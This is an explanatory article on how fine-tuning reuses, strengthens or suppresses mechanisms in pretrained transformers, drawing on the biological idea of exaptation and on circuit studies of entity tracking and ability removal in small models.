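# Reuse of pretrained mechanisms in neural networks: what fine-tuning changes, and when a mechanism's role explains its origin

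## Exaptation, and what reuse means in a neural network

Developers usually train a large language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, teaches the network to predict text and takes most of the computing time. Later rounds of fine-tuning teach it to follow instructions or work through mathematics problems. The pretrained network already contains many mechanisms, such as those that copy a name from earlier in the text or continue a repeated pattern. When a fine-tuned model can do something new, it may be reusing these mechanisms, or fine-tuning may have built new ones. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by comparing the network's internal mechanisms before and after fine-tuning.

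Biologists have dealt with a similar question for much longer, because evolution also works with existing parts and an organ's present use can be a poor guide to how it arose. They use the term exaptation for a feature that serves a use it did not evolve for, and the term has begun to appear in a few papers on neural networks.

### Adaptation and exaptation

The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba coined the term "exaptation" in *Exaptation* (1982) because they thought biologists were confusing two senses of "adaptation". In the historical sense, an adaptation is a feature that natural selection built for the role it now plays. In the other sense, an adaptation is any feature that helps an organism survive and reproduce, whatever its origin. The same features often fit both senses, which is probably why the confusion lasted.

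Gould and Vrba took from Darwin an example of a trait whose current use does not explain its origin. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, and the gaps between them help the head through the birth canal and may even be essential for birth. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to climb out of a broken egg, have the same gaps. Darwin concluded that the gaps come from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later took advantage of them.

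Gould and Vrba used "adaptation" only in its historical sense, for a feature that promotes fitness and that selection built for its current role. An exaptation also promotes fitness in its current role, but selection did not build it for that role; evolution co-opted it. They called what an adaptation does its function and what an exaptation does its effect. Their umbrella term, "aptation", covers any feature that currently promotes fitness, whatever its origin.

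An exaptation may have begun as an adaptation for something else, or as a feature with no function at all. Biologists already called the first case "preadaptation", though the word embarrassed them because it sounded as if evolution had planned ahead. The second case had no name, and Gould and Vrba thought it was more important. They wrote that they would not have bothered with the paper if every exaptation had begun as an adaptation.

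A spandrel is an unavoidable by-product of how the rest of a structure fits together, such as the tapering triangles that form between arches when a builder sets a dome on them. The triangles under the dome of St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics so well designed that they look like the reason for the architecture. Gould and Lewontin (1979) used this example in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* to warn biologists against inferring a feature's origin from its present use.

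The best-known exaptation is the feather. Gould and Vrba described a history of feathers that was common at the time, but said they were not vouching for it. In this history, feathers first evolved to keep a small animal warm. Larger feathers along the arms then helped it catch insects, and feathered arms were used for flight only later. On this account, the basic feather is an adaptation for warmth and an exaptation for catching insects, while the large arm feathers are an adaptation for catching insects and an exaptation for flight.

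Once flight mattered to survival, selection modified feathers to make them better for flying. Gould and Vrba called such refinements secondary adaptations. A modern flight feather therefore combines an old design with newer modifications. The black heron of Africa also uses its wings for fishing. It spreads them over shallow water and fishes in their shade, yet its wings seem no different from those of close relatives that never do this. The wing is therefore an exaptation for shading, while the inherited behaviour of holding the wings that way is an adaptation for fishing.

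In 1982, Gould and Vrba described the fossil that would settle whether feathers first evolved for flight: a small running dinosaur, ancestral to birds and covered in feathers. None was known then, but such fossils have since turned up, mostly in Early Cretaceous rocks in China. Xu and Barrett (2025), in *The origin and early evolution of feathers*, review them and conclude that feathers came before both birds and flight. The earliest known feathers were simple filaments, which most likely served for insulation, camouflage or display.

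The middle of the story is much less certain. The uses of the first vaned feathers on dinosaur forelimbs remain unclear, according to *Escape behaviors in prey and the evolution of pennaceous plumage in dinosaurs*, which proposes that dinosaurs displayed them to startle prey out of hiding. In its experiments, grasshoppers fled more often from a robotic dinosaur when it had feathered forelimbs. This is evidence that the display would have worked, but experiments on living grasshoppers can't show whether selection ever acted on it.

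### The transformer and how developers train it

Nearly all the networks in this field are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position. For every position the network keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token and which the network updates layer by layer. Each layer contains a number of attention heads and one MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron). Every one of these components reads from the stream and adds its output back to it:

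stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP layer

Because outputs add up and nothing overwrites them wholesale, a component late in the network can read what a much earlier one wrote.

MLP layers work on each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a set of numbers called a query and compares it with another set, called a key, at that position and each earlier one. It turns the results into weights that sum to one, uses them to mix what it reads at those positions, and adds the mixture to the stream. Training can therefore change which positions a head attends to without changing what it writes after reading them, or the reverse. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities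 for the next token.

A language model that continues the text "Maria lent Tom her bicycle, and on Friday Tom returned it to" with "Maria" may contain an attention head that attends from the last word back to "Maria" and produces an output that raises that name's score. Researchers have found such heads in real models and call them name movers.

Pretraining starts with random weights, which an algorithm adjusts over an enormous quantity of text to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The result is the base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of adjustment on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. It is called SFT-distillation when a stronger model wrote the answers along with its reasoning. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update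 makes the better ones more likely. RL can only reward answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, whereas supervised examples can push it towards text it would almost never have written.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces how many numbers either kind of fine-tuning has to train. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W, so the network uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so LoRA trains only 65,536 numbers. Related methods place the additions elsewhere. *NeuroAda* (2025), for example, adds a few trainable increments to each neuron's strongest input connections, and developers can merge these increments into the frozen weights after training. Freezing the old weights does not guarantee that a network keeps its old mechanisms, because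 a small addition in an early layer changes what every later head receives.

### How researchers find a circuit and test it

A transformer can be drawn as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever one component uses another's output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that carries out a given task. To find one, researchers choose a task and a set of prompts, then search for the nodes and edges that matter for the task.

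The simplest tool is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts and see how the model's behavior changes. The average is a little easier to justify, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. But ablation can spoil an answer by removing general information as well as the specific fact being studied. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations also encode that the text is in English and concerns a place, so disabling a component that handles any of this information could change the answer.

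Patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one component's output with the saved value. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark is in the prompt. The same procedure would find the components that carry information about language if the saved activations came from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

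The direction of patching also matters. Putting activations from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting original activations into the altered run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show why these differ. Suppose a third component needs input from both A and B. Disturbing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does nothing, because B's output is still altered. If the third component needs only one of the two inputs, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, but disturbing A alone does nothing, so an experimenter who only disturbs A will conclude that A does not matter.

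Transformers do contain such redundancy. When researchers ablate a name mover head, a previously idle backup head can take over part of its work. In one set of experiments that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only about 30% of what the first head contributed. This seriously complicates any claim that a base model had no trace of some mechanism, since a head can look nearly useless under ablation and still be doing the job.

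Because testing components one by one is slow, automated methods have largely replaced it. One popular program, ACDC, removes edges that hardly affect the output. Attribution patching is faster but less accurate. It estimates the effect of every edge at once by multiplying the difference between two saved activations by the gradient of the task score, which treats the network as locally linear.

Researchers usually test the result for faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If the full model answers 80% of prompts correctly and the circuit alone answers 72%, faithfulness is 90%. *MechRL* (2026) defines faithfulness differently, comparing the next-token probabilities of the circuit and the full model on a scale where an empty circuit gets 0 and a perfect match gets 1. A circuit should also leave out parts it doesn't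 need (minimality) and include all the important ones (completeness).

These scores depend on choices that are easy to overlook. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *CircuitKIT* that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a circuit may match the model's average performance on a task and still poorly predict what the model does on any single prompt. Patching also cannot find the parts of a circuit that handle information shared by both prompts in a pair. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the two prompts of each pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copied the name, though mean ablation found it. A study of the bicycle sentence would fail in the same way if "Maria" were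 the right answer to both prompts in every pair.

The result most relevant to before-and-after comparisons comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five small language models a plain copying task (after A B C D … A B C, the model should answer D) and varied only how common the tokens were in the pretraining text. ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, returned 75 of them. The circuits differed between rare and common tokens, and even between repeated searches with the same kind of token. But the circuits for rare and common tokens did the same thing. Edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

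To check that the method can detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used separate components, and the method found the difference. They made all these comparisons within single models, but someone could make the same error across models by running ACDC on a base model and its fine-tuned version, getting two different sets of edges and reporting a new circuit. A fair test would run each circuit on the other's conditions and see whether it still works.

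### Strengthening, recruitment, repurposing and new construction

In a network, training takes the place of natural selection. Training favoured a mechanism for some use if it adjusted the weights as it did because the mechanism improved predictions, or scores, in that use. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough to give a part a function, and some biologists object to the concept of exaptation itself. Further training can affect an existing mechanism in several ways, which are easiest to see with an example. Suppose a base model has one head that copies names in sentences like the one about Maria's bicycle.

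Strengthening means that a mechanism keeps its operation and task but performs better. After developers fine-tune the model on more stories of the same sort, the head still copies names in stories, but it places 90% of its attention on the right name, up from 60%, and the model makes fewer mistakes.

In recruitment, a mechanism keeps its operation but comes to serve a new task. The developers train the model to read a contract and state who has to pay, which the base model could not do. The head still copies whatever name it attends to, but earlier layers now mark the paying party so that the head attends to it. Ablating the head used to have no effect on the model's answers to questions about contracts, but now it ruins them.

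Repurposing goes further, because an existing component or representation does something new when its operation or its effect on later computation changes. Suppose the developers want a model that removes names from court records. The head still attends to the name, but its output now lowers the name's score, and the model prints "the claimant" instead. The same result could occur without any change in the head if a later MLP layer learned to suppress the name in response to the head's output.

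In an example of new construction, nothing in the base model copies names. One of its heads attends to the first token of every text and has no measurable effect. After fine-tuning, this head copies names. The computation is new in the sense that it has no identifiable predecessor in the base model, although the head already existed because the network's design fixes the number of heads. A predecessor could easily have been missed, given backup heads and the blind spots of patching.

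Recruitment and repurposing both count as exaptation. Recruitment resembles the heron's wing, which does a second job without modification. Repurposing is closer to another of Gould and Vrba's cases, in which a spare copy of the gene for a bacteria-killing enzyme changed into the gene for a protein that helps make milk sugar. Strictly, Gould and Vrba would call the inherited part the exaptation and the later changes secondary adaptations. A single fine-tuning run can easily do both, recruiting the head for contracts and then sharpening it on them.

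Deciding what counts as a new task is harder. Pretraining has only one task, predicting the next token, which researchers divide into name copying, arithmetic and so on for their own purposes. Internet text includes contracts and questions about them. If the head already helped the base model with a few such questions, then its work on contracts after fine-tuning counts as strengthening an existing use, even if that use looks new to the developers.

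The literature does not distinguish between these cases, and "reuse" can mean any of them except new construction. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), a "reused" subnetwork is one that formed during training on an artificial language and was later used to model English. *Do Mice Grok?* (2024) describes an animal that "can repurpose existing features", but in the network that models the effect, the features do not change and only the final readout does, which makes it a case of recruitment. "New circuit" can likewise mean a new computation or only a new list of edges.

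The term "exaptation" has also been used loosely. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) froze layers taken from Gemma 4 31B, which the paper describes as trained only on text, and trained a thin interface around them for tasks such as copying strings of bits and moving cubes with a simulated robot arm. Four heads that match or copy words in English sentences were also among the most important for the bit tasks. On the cube task, silencing one of them cut the success rate from 63% to 10%, while silencing another head in the same layer cut it to 47%. The contrast was weaker over five training runs. Bektursun describes the heads as "repurposed" from text copying, but "recruited" is the better word because their weights never changed.

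Even recruitment is only partly proven there. The experiments show that the robot controller depends on the head, but not that the head is copying anything when it helps to move a cube. A patching test designed to transfer the matching information between runs failed. The four heads alone were also not enough to perform any of the tasks.

### Why an exaptation claim needs a before and an after

Suppose a researcher has only the finished model from the contract example, and finds that ablating one head spoils both the stories and the contracts. The head may have formed for stories during pretraining and been reused for contracts during fine-tuning. It may have served both since pretraining. Or it may have formed for contracts during fine-tuning and later helped with stories too. All three histories can end in the same weights, and ablating or patching the finished network can't distinguish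 them, because these methods measure only what a part does now. An exaptation claim is about a change of use, so it needs evidence from before the change as well as after it.

Gould and Vrba faced this problem with the spotted hyena. Females have genitals that look almost exactly like males', and hyenas inspect one another's genitals when they meet. The zoologist Hans Kruuk inferred that the female organs had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested instead that the organs were a by-product of the male hormones that made females large and dominant, and were only later used in the greeting. Measurements published in 1979 did find as much of these hormones in females' blood as in males'. Yet Gould and Vrba admitted that selection could instead have raised the hormones for the sake of the greeting, with large size as the by-product, and the hormone levels of living hyenas fit both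 explanations.

Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over palaeontologists because a saved copy of the base model is a complete ancestor that they can still run. They can give the base and fine-tuned models the same prompts, ablate the same head in both, and move activations between them. To support a claim of recruitment, they need to show that the head performed its old function in the base model, that it did not already perform the new one there, and that it does so after fine-tuning. Copies saved partway through training can also show the order in which these changes happened. These comparisons require the base model that was actually fine-tuned, which some developers don't release. A base model from another training run is at best a close relative, and its functions may be divided differently among its heads.

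## Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) made this kind of before-and-after comparison in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, the paper researchers cite most often for the view that fine-tuning strengthens mechanisms a model already has. They could do so because the base model, Llama-7B, and several models fine-tuned from it were publicly available. All of these models date from 2023 and are small and weak by current standards.

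Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts about the people and things in a text. Each prompt describes seven boxes labeled with random letters ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and ends with "Box F contains the". The right next word is "apple", and a model that picked one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time. In an older version of the test, the description read "Box F contains the apple". They reversed the wording so that a model could not succeed by finding the earlier "Box F contains the" and copying the next word.

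The study compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared online. Goat was fine-tuned with LoRA on about a million arithmetic problems generated by a Python script (Liu and Low, 2023, *Goat*). FLoat had the same arithmetic training without LoRA, so all its weights could change. Llama answered 66% of the box questions correctly and Vicuna 67%, but Goat and FLoat both reached 82%.

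### The circuit in Llama

To find the heads responsible, Prakash and colleagues used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another. The replacement activations came from a prompt with different boxes, different objects and a different question. They scored each path by the relative change in the probability of the right answer, so a drop from 0.60 to 0.45 scored (0.45 − 0.60)/0.60 = −0.25. They kept the paths with the most negative scores, beginning with heads that affect the output directly and working backwards. This gave them 90 heads in four groups, and dropping those that contributed less than 1% left 72. A head that works at two positions counts twice in these totals.

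In the apple example, the process starts at the first mention of the label F, where the five heads of group D attend mostly to the words of the same clause. When the label appears again in the question, the 20 heads of group C attend back to its first mention and pick up the position of the apple in the list. The seven heads of group B carry this position to the last word of the prompt. There, the 40 heads of group A use it to attend to "apple" where it first appeared and copy the word directly into the output, so the word itself never passes through groups D, C and B.

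### The same heads in the fine-tuned models

The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in all four models. They kept every MLP layer but replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
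| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

In Goat, for example, the Llama circuit alone has an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the full Goat model, which gives a faithfulness of 0.73/0.82 = 0.89. Random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero. The circuit therefore still works after fine-tuning, and in Goat it is more accurate than the full Llama model.

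But 89% overstates the old circuit's role in the improvement, because Llama already had most of that accuracy. Goat gained 16 percentage points over Llama, while the old circuit on its own gained only 7 in Goat and 6 in FLoat. More than half of the improvement seems to depend on heads outside the original 72, though this division is rough because the effects of ablation don't simply add up.

The same heads might also do different things before and after fine-tuning. To test this, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking (DCM), an existing method that searches for heads carrying a particular kind of information. For example, suppose the original prompt puts a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a coin in Box C, and asks about Box A. An altered prompt puts a pot in Box X, a hat in Box Y and a key in Box B, and asks about Box B. The experimenter copies the outputs of some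 heads from the altered run into the original run. If those heads carry the object, the answer becomes "key". If they carry the label, it becomes "cup", which is in Box B in the original. If they carry the position, it becomes "coin", the third object in the original list.

DCM selects which heads to copy by adjusting an on-off switch for each head to make the target answer as likely as possible, with a penalty that keeps the set small. It can therefore find heads that matter only in combination, which patching one head at a time would miss. In Llama, all 40 heads in group A carried the object, while five of the seven in group B and 14 of the 20 in group C carried the position. Group D carried none of the three kinds of information, and its exact role is still unknown.

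The researchers tested the same heads in the other models on 500 new examples of each kind and found that their roles did not change. The heads that fetch the object worked better in the fine-tuned models, by 20% in Goat. The heads that handle position performed about as well in Vicuna and Goat as in Llama, and better in FLoat.

Further tests on Llama suggested that "position" means something like a count of object-box pairs from the start of the prompt. Adding irrelevant text at the start made less difference than adding another object in a box. But even in the most successful test, patching the position heads produced the expected object only 38% of the time, so the model must use more than a simple count.

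### Moving activations between models

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step had improved. The method runs two models on the same prompt and copies activations from one into the other. The researchers copied the outputs of selected heads from Goat or FLoat into the matching heads of Llama, one group at a time.

Copying the activations of Goat's object-fetching heads (group A) into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to the full level of the fine-tuned models. Copying those of the position heads (group B) also raised it substantially. Goat's activations would have been useless to Llama if fine-tuning had changed how the heads encode information, so this result is probably the best evidence in the paper that the two models share a mechanism.

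The result is much weaker evidence about where the improvement came from. Group A writes the answer, so copying its output is almost the same as copying Goat's answer. If an earlier head had improved and group A had only received a better signal, the experiment would have given the same result.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem by transplanting a component's weights instead of its activations. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B on a task that required answers in capital letters. Activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, whereas weight patching pointed to MLP neurons in earlier layers. The heads mattered for the behaviour, but much of the relevant change from training was upstream of them.

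Liu and Low applied LoRA only to the attention matrices when they fine-tuned Llama to make Goat, so the two models have the same MLP weights. Goat's improvement in entity tracking must therefore come from changed attention weights, but cross-model activation patching can't show which heads contain the relevant changes. Copying the weights of one group of heads at a time from Goat into Llama would test this more directly.

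### The larger circuits in Goat and FLoat

When the researchers searched for the circuit afresh in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads in each, more than twice as many as in Llama. The new circuits roughly contained Llama's circuit. They had the same four groups of heads, with the same roles wherever DCM could identify one.

| Group | Role | Heads in Llama's circuit | Heads in Goat's circuit | Shared |
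|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fetches the object | 40 | 68 | 27 |
| B | passes on the position | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| C | detects the position | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| D | reads the clause | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| Total | | 72 | 175 | 54 |

FLoat's circuit also shared 54 heads with Llama's. Goat's new circuit had an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for the full Goat model, and FLoat's new circuit matched its full model's accuracy of 0.82. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had added components to the circuit.

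There is reason to doubt this. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep, so the researchers chose the number themselves. They started with 90 heads for Llama and 200 for each of the arithmetic models. Pruning then removed 18 heads from Llama's circuit and 25 from each of the others, so much of the difference in circuit size existed before pruning. A fairer comparison would start every search with the same number of heads.

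Llama also had heads outside its 72-head circuit, perhaps backups, that could evidently do part of the task before any arithmetic training. Ablating all of group A reduced accuracy to zero in the isolated circuit but only to 0.19 in the full model. Ablating group B reduced accuracy to 0.02 in the circuit and 0.23 in the full model.

Running Goat's circuit inside the original Llama gave the result that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning adds components. The circuit scored 0.77, well above Llama's own circuit and the full model, which scored 0.66. So this larger set of heads could already track boxes better than Llama normally did, without fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues suspect that other heads in Llama work against the right answer, and that ablating them helped. If so, arithmetic training may have improved Goat partly by weakening this interference. FLoat's circuit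 gained less in Llama, reaching 0.69.

Fine-tuning mostly strengthened the existing mechanism. The original heads do the same job better, and their outputs work in either model. Some of the additional heads may have been recruited from other tasks, but showing that would require finding out what they did in Llama. The comparison also covers only which heads belong to the circuit, so it could miss changes in the connections between them. A later study of arithmetic found that fine-tuning changed the connections between components more than the components themselves.

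### Evidence from newer models

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found the same four groups of heads in two other models, CodeLlama-13B (106 heads) and Gemma-2-2B (50 heads). They also studied prompts that add an object later, such as "Put the watch into Box 1". In CodeLlama, the circuit for added objects shared many heads with the original circuit in groups A and B but few in groups C and D. Yet exchanging the two circuits' group D heads preserved much of the accuracy. Different heads did the same job within a single model, which is another reason to interpret the lists of 72 and 175 heads cautiously.

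Tang and colleagues also found a crude mechanism for removing objects. "Remove the hat from Box 0" makes CodeLlama less likely to name the hat for any box. When the hat was in Box 3, so that the instruction should have had no effect, the model wrongly left it out of Box 3 in 84% of cases. CodeLlama-13B is Llama-2-13B after further training on code, and the same kind of suppression appears in Llama-2-13B, so it seems to predate the code training. However, this comparison covered only how the models ranked possible answers, not their attention heads.

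Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, had models swap the contents of two boxes. In Gemma2-9B, a circuit of just 38 of the 672 attention heads answered 89% of the questions correctly. Random sets of heads managed 34%, while the whole model scored 100%. One group of heads selected where in the prompt to fetch the answer from, much like the position heads in Llama. Oh and Demberg used the groups from Prakash and colleagues as a guide when interpreting their own, so the resemblance is not entirely independent evidence.

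The position account has held up less well. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on similar tasks. With 20 groups of items, position explained answers well for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The models also used a lexical mechanism, which finds the answer through the word paired with it, and a reflexive mechanism, which uses a pointer straight to the answer word. In one Gemma model, a formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's predictions with a similarity of about 0.95, while position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing evenly among the items.

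This matters for the Llama comparison because sentences like "The apple is in Box F" put the object before the label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely on the reflexive pointer when the words are in this order. The DCM tests could not have detected such a pointer, because their altered prompts contained different objects, and a pointer copied from an altered prompt would have led to a word that wasn't in the original. If Llama and Goat also use such pointers, fine-tuning could have strengthened or even created them without changing the DCM results.

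These newer studies suggest that circuits of this general kind are common, but none of them compares a circuit before and after fine-tuning. The evidence on how fine-tuning affects entity tracking still comes from Llama-7B and the three models fine-tuned from it.

### Why arithmetic training might help with boxes

Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic, without any box problems. Further training alone doesn't explain their improvement, since Vicuna was also fine-tuned and gained only one point. Either the models used the lookup mechanism for arithmetic and training improved it for that reason, or its improvement was a by-product of other changes.

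The first explanation is plausible because the arithmetic answers involve a lot of copying. Liu and Low trained Goat to write out its steps for long multiplication. To calculate 397 × 4429, it copies the numbers from the question, splits 397 into 300 + 90 + 7, and works out three products. It then adds the first two and copies the third:

1328700 + 398610 + 31003 = 1727310 + 31003

Finding the third number in a sum is a little like finding the object in the third box. The same attention heads might do both, but the similarity between the tasks doesn't show that they do.

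The improvement may also be narrower than "better entity tracking" suggests. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared Llama and FLoat on the older version of the test, with its original wording. When nothing had happened to a box, FLoat scored 89.3% and Llama 97.9%. When objects had moved in or out, FLoat scored 5.9% and Llama 4.3%, and neither beat a baseline of informed guessing. The prompts were different, so these results don't contradict the rise from 66% to 82%, but they show that it doesn't extend to every test of the same ability.

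They found no consistent benefit from mathematical training in other models either. A version of Mistral trained on worked mathematics problems usually did worse than the original, which suggests that practice with calculations does not reliably improve entity tracking. Training on code gave clearer gains, perhaps because writing correct code requires keeping track of variables, though the code datasets were also often far larger.

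A first test would be to ablate the position and object heads while Goat does long multiplication. If Goat starts copying the wrong numbers, and ablating random heads does much less damage, then the arithmetic uses these heads. Patching could make the test more specific. Position signals from a problem where Goat should copy the second number, patched into another problem, should make it copy the second number there too. The same experiments on Llama would show whether the heads already did this before fine-tuning.

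Even a positive result would show only that Goat now uses the heads for arithmetic. Testing whether arithmetic drove their improvement would require repeating the fine-tuning with those heads' weights frozen. If the model then did worse at arithmetic than one trained with random heads frozen, training had improved the heads because that helped with arithmetic. If arithmetic was unaffected but the gain on the box task disappeared, the gain would look more like a by-product, although other heads might have learned to do the arithmetic instead.

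Changing the training data would help separate the two explanations. Goat can learn addition and subtraction without writing out any steps, so one copy of Llama could train on those alone and another on long multiplication, where the written steps involve a lot of copying. If only the second model improved at tracking the contents of boxes, copying would be the likely cause.

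## Abilities that seem to disappear during fine-tuning

Arithmetic training made Llama better at tracking boxes, but fine-tuning can also make a model worse at something it used to do well. This can be accidental or deliberate, as when developers train a model to stop producing toxic text. In either case, the mechanism behind the lost ability may be gone, or it may remain while something blocks its effect on the output. If it remains, later training could restore the ability, even by accident.

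### Networks with known abilities

Nobody has a full list of what a model like Llama can do, so it is hard to prove that one of its abilities has survived fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) therefore worked mostly with small networks whose abilities they had chosen. They made some of these with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. One network was compiled, without any training, to count how often the letter a occurs in a string, and the researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's.

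Real models learn their abilities, so Jain and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters from scratch. Its training strings came from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds a string by repeatedly replacing symbols with randomly chosen permitted alternatives. Each example named a task, such as counting the a's, and ended with the answer. In pretraining, the researchers varied the share of counting examples that were about b's from 0.1% to 30%, to control how well the network could count b's before fine-tuning.

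Some of the fine-tuning data was designed to allow a shortcut. Every string in it had exactly one more b than a, so a network could find the number of b's by counting the a's and adding one. Networks that had rarely counted b's in pretraining took the shortcut and failed on strings where it didn't work. Their accuracy at counting a's also collapsed, so they seemed to have lost that ability.

### Finding the wrapper

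Jain and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning leaves the old ability intact and adds a "wrapper", a small, localised transformation, on top of it. Here the old ability counts the a's and the wrapper adds one to the count. If the wrapper also acts when the model is asked for the number of a's, the answer is wrong even though the count was right.

To find the wrapper, they looked for neurons whose removal would help with the old task. For each neuron, they multiplied its weights θ by the gradient of the loss L on counting a's. Setting the weights to zero changes this loss by roughly

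−θ · ∂L/∂θ

so removing the neurons with the largest products should help most. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the network's accuracy on a's, while its accuracy on b's fell. Pruning can in principle create a new behaviour, but deleting a dozen neurons is very unlikely to create a counter.

They also used probes, simple linear classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. In most of the fine-tuned networks, a probe could still read the number of a's about as well as before. This is weaker evidence, since a probe can find information that the network no longer uses. The result is also unsurprising in networks that learned the shortcut, because the shortcut uses the number of a's to work out the number of b's. These networks are a case of recruitment, since they use the old counter for a new task.

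A better test is to train a network against its old ability. In one experiment, researchers trained networks to give the number of b's whenever a prompt asked for the number of a's. Afterward, they could usually still recover the number of a's with probes.

Another experiment used neither probes nor pruning. During pretraining, any of three tokens could signal a counting task, but two of them were used only for counting a's. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned networks to count b's when given the third token, and the networks then failed to count a's when that token was used to request it. Given either of the other tokens, networks that had been trained to count b's often enough in pretraining still counted a's perfectly, so the ability had clearly survived in them.

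### The relearning test

Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned networks on the old task again, which they called reverse fine-tuning. They argued that if an ability returns within a few steps, fine-tuning did not meaningfully alter it.

After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to count b's, networks that had often counted b's in pretraining relearned to count a's in 100 to 1,000 steps. Networks that had rarely counted b's in pretraining took about 3,000 steps. This was only modestly faster than a network that had learned to count b's but not a's, which took about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The networks that took about 3,000 steps include those in which pruning had revealed wrappers.

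The researchers repeated the test on 91-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, this time trying to remove the ability to write a plot twist. The most effective method was to label stories without twists as having one, which taught the model to ignore the instruction. They then trained the models on stories that all had twists. As a control, they gave the same training to a model pretrained without twist stories. The table shows how many of the stories written at each stage had a twist, according to an automatic classifier.

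| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models started at 12%, so the comparison is fair, and the models that had once written twists improved more than the control. But the control also learned quickly, and without it the researchers could easily have mistaken all of the early improvement for revival. The samples also seem to be small, since almost all the percentages in the full results are multiples of one sixteenth. That suggests about 16 stories per figure, so 56% against 31% may be nine stories against five. The loss on twist stories is probably more reliable, and it supports the same conclusion. The fine-tuned models' loss fell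 within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

### When fine-tuning changed the old ability

The learning rate made the biggest difference. In the compiled counting network, a learning rate of 0.001 left the attention on the a's. At 0.01, the attention moved to the b's if the data had no shortcut. Reverse fine-tuning could still revive the old ability at that rate, but not at 0.1. In the networks trained on the grammar, probes lost accuracy only when the researchers used the higher of two learning rates and the network had rarely counted b's in pretraining.

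Another compiled program sorted the letters in a string and read out the fifth largest. Fine-tuning it to read out a different position usually distorted the sorting step, and the network did badly at the new task. At the lowest learning rate, fine-tuning changed only the reading step, and the network did well because the sorting step it needed was still intact.

The length of fine-tuning matters too. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a grammar with four levels of rules, then fine-tuned them for up to 10 million steps on strings that used only half the rules. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules but could still interpret them when they appeared earlier in a string. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

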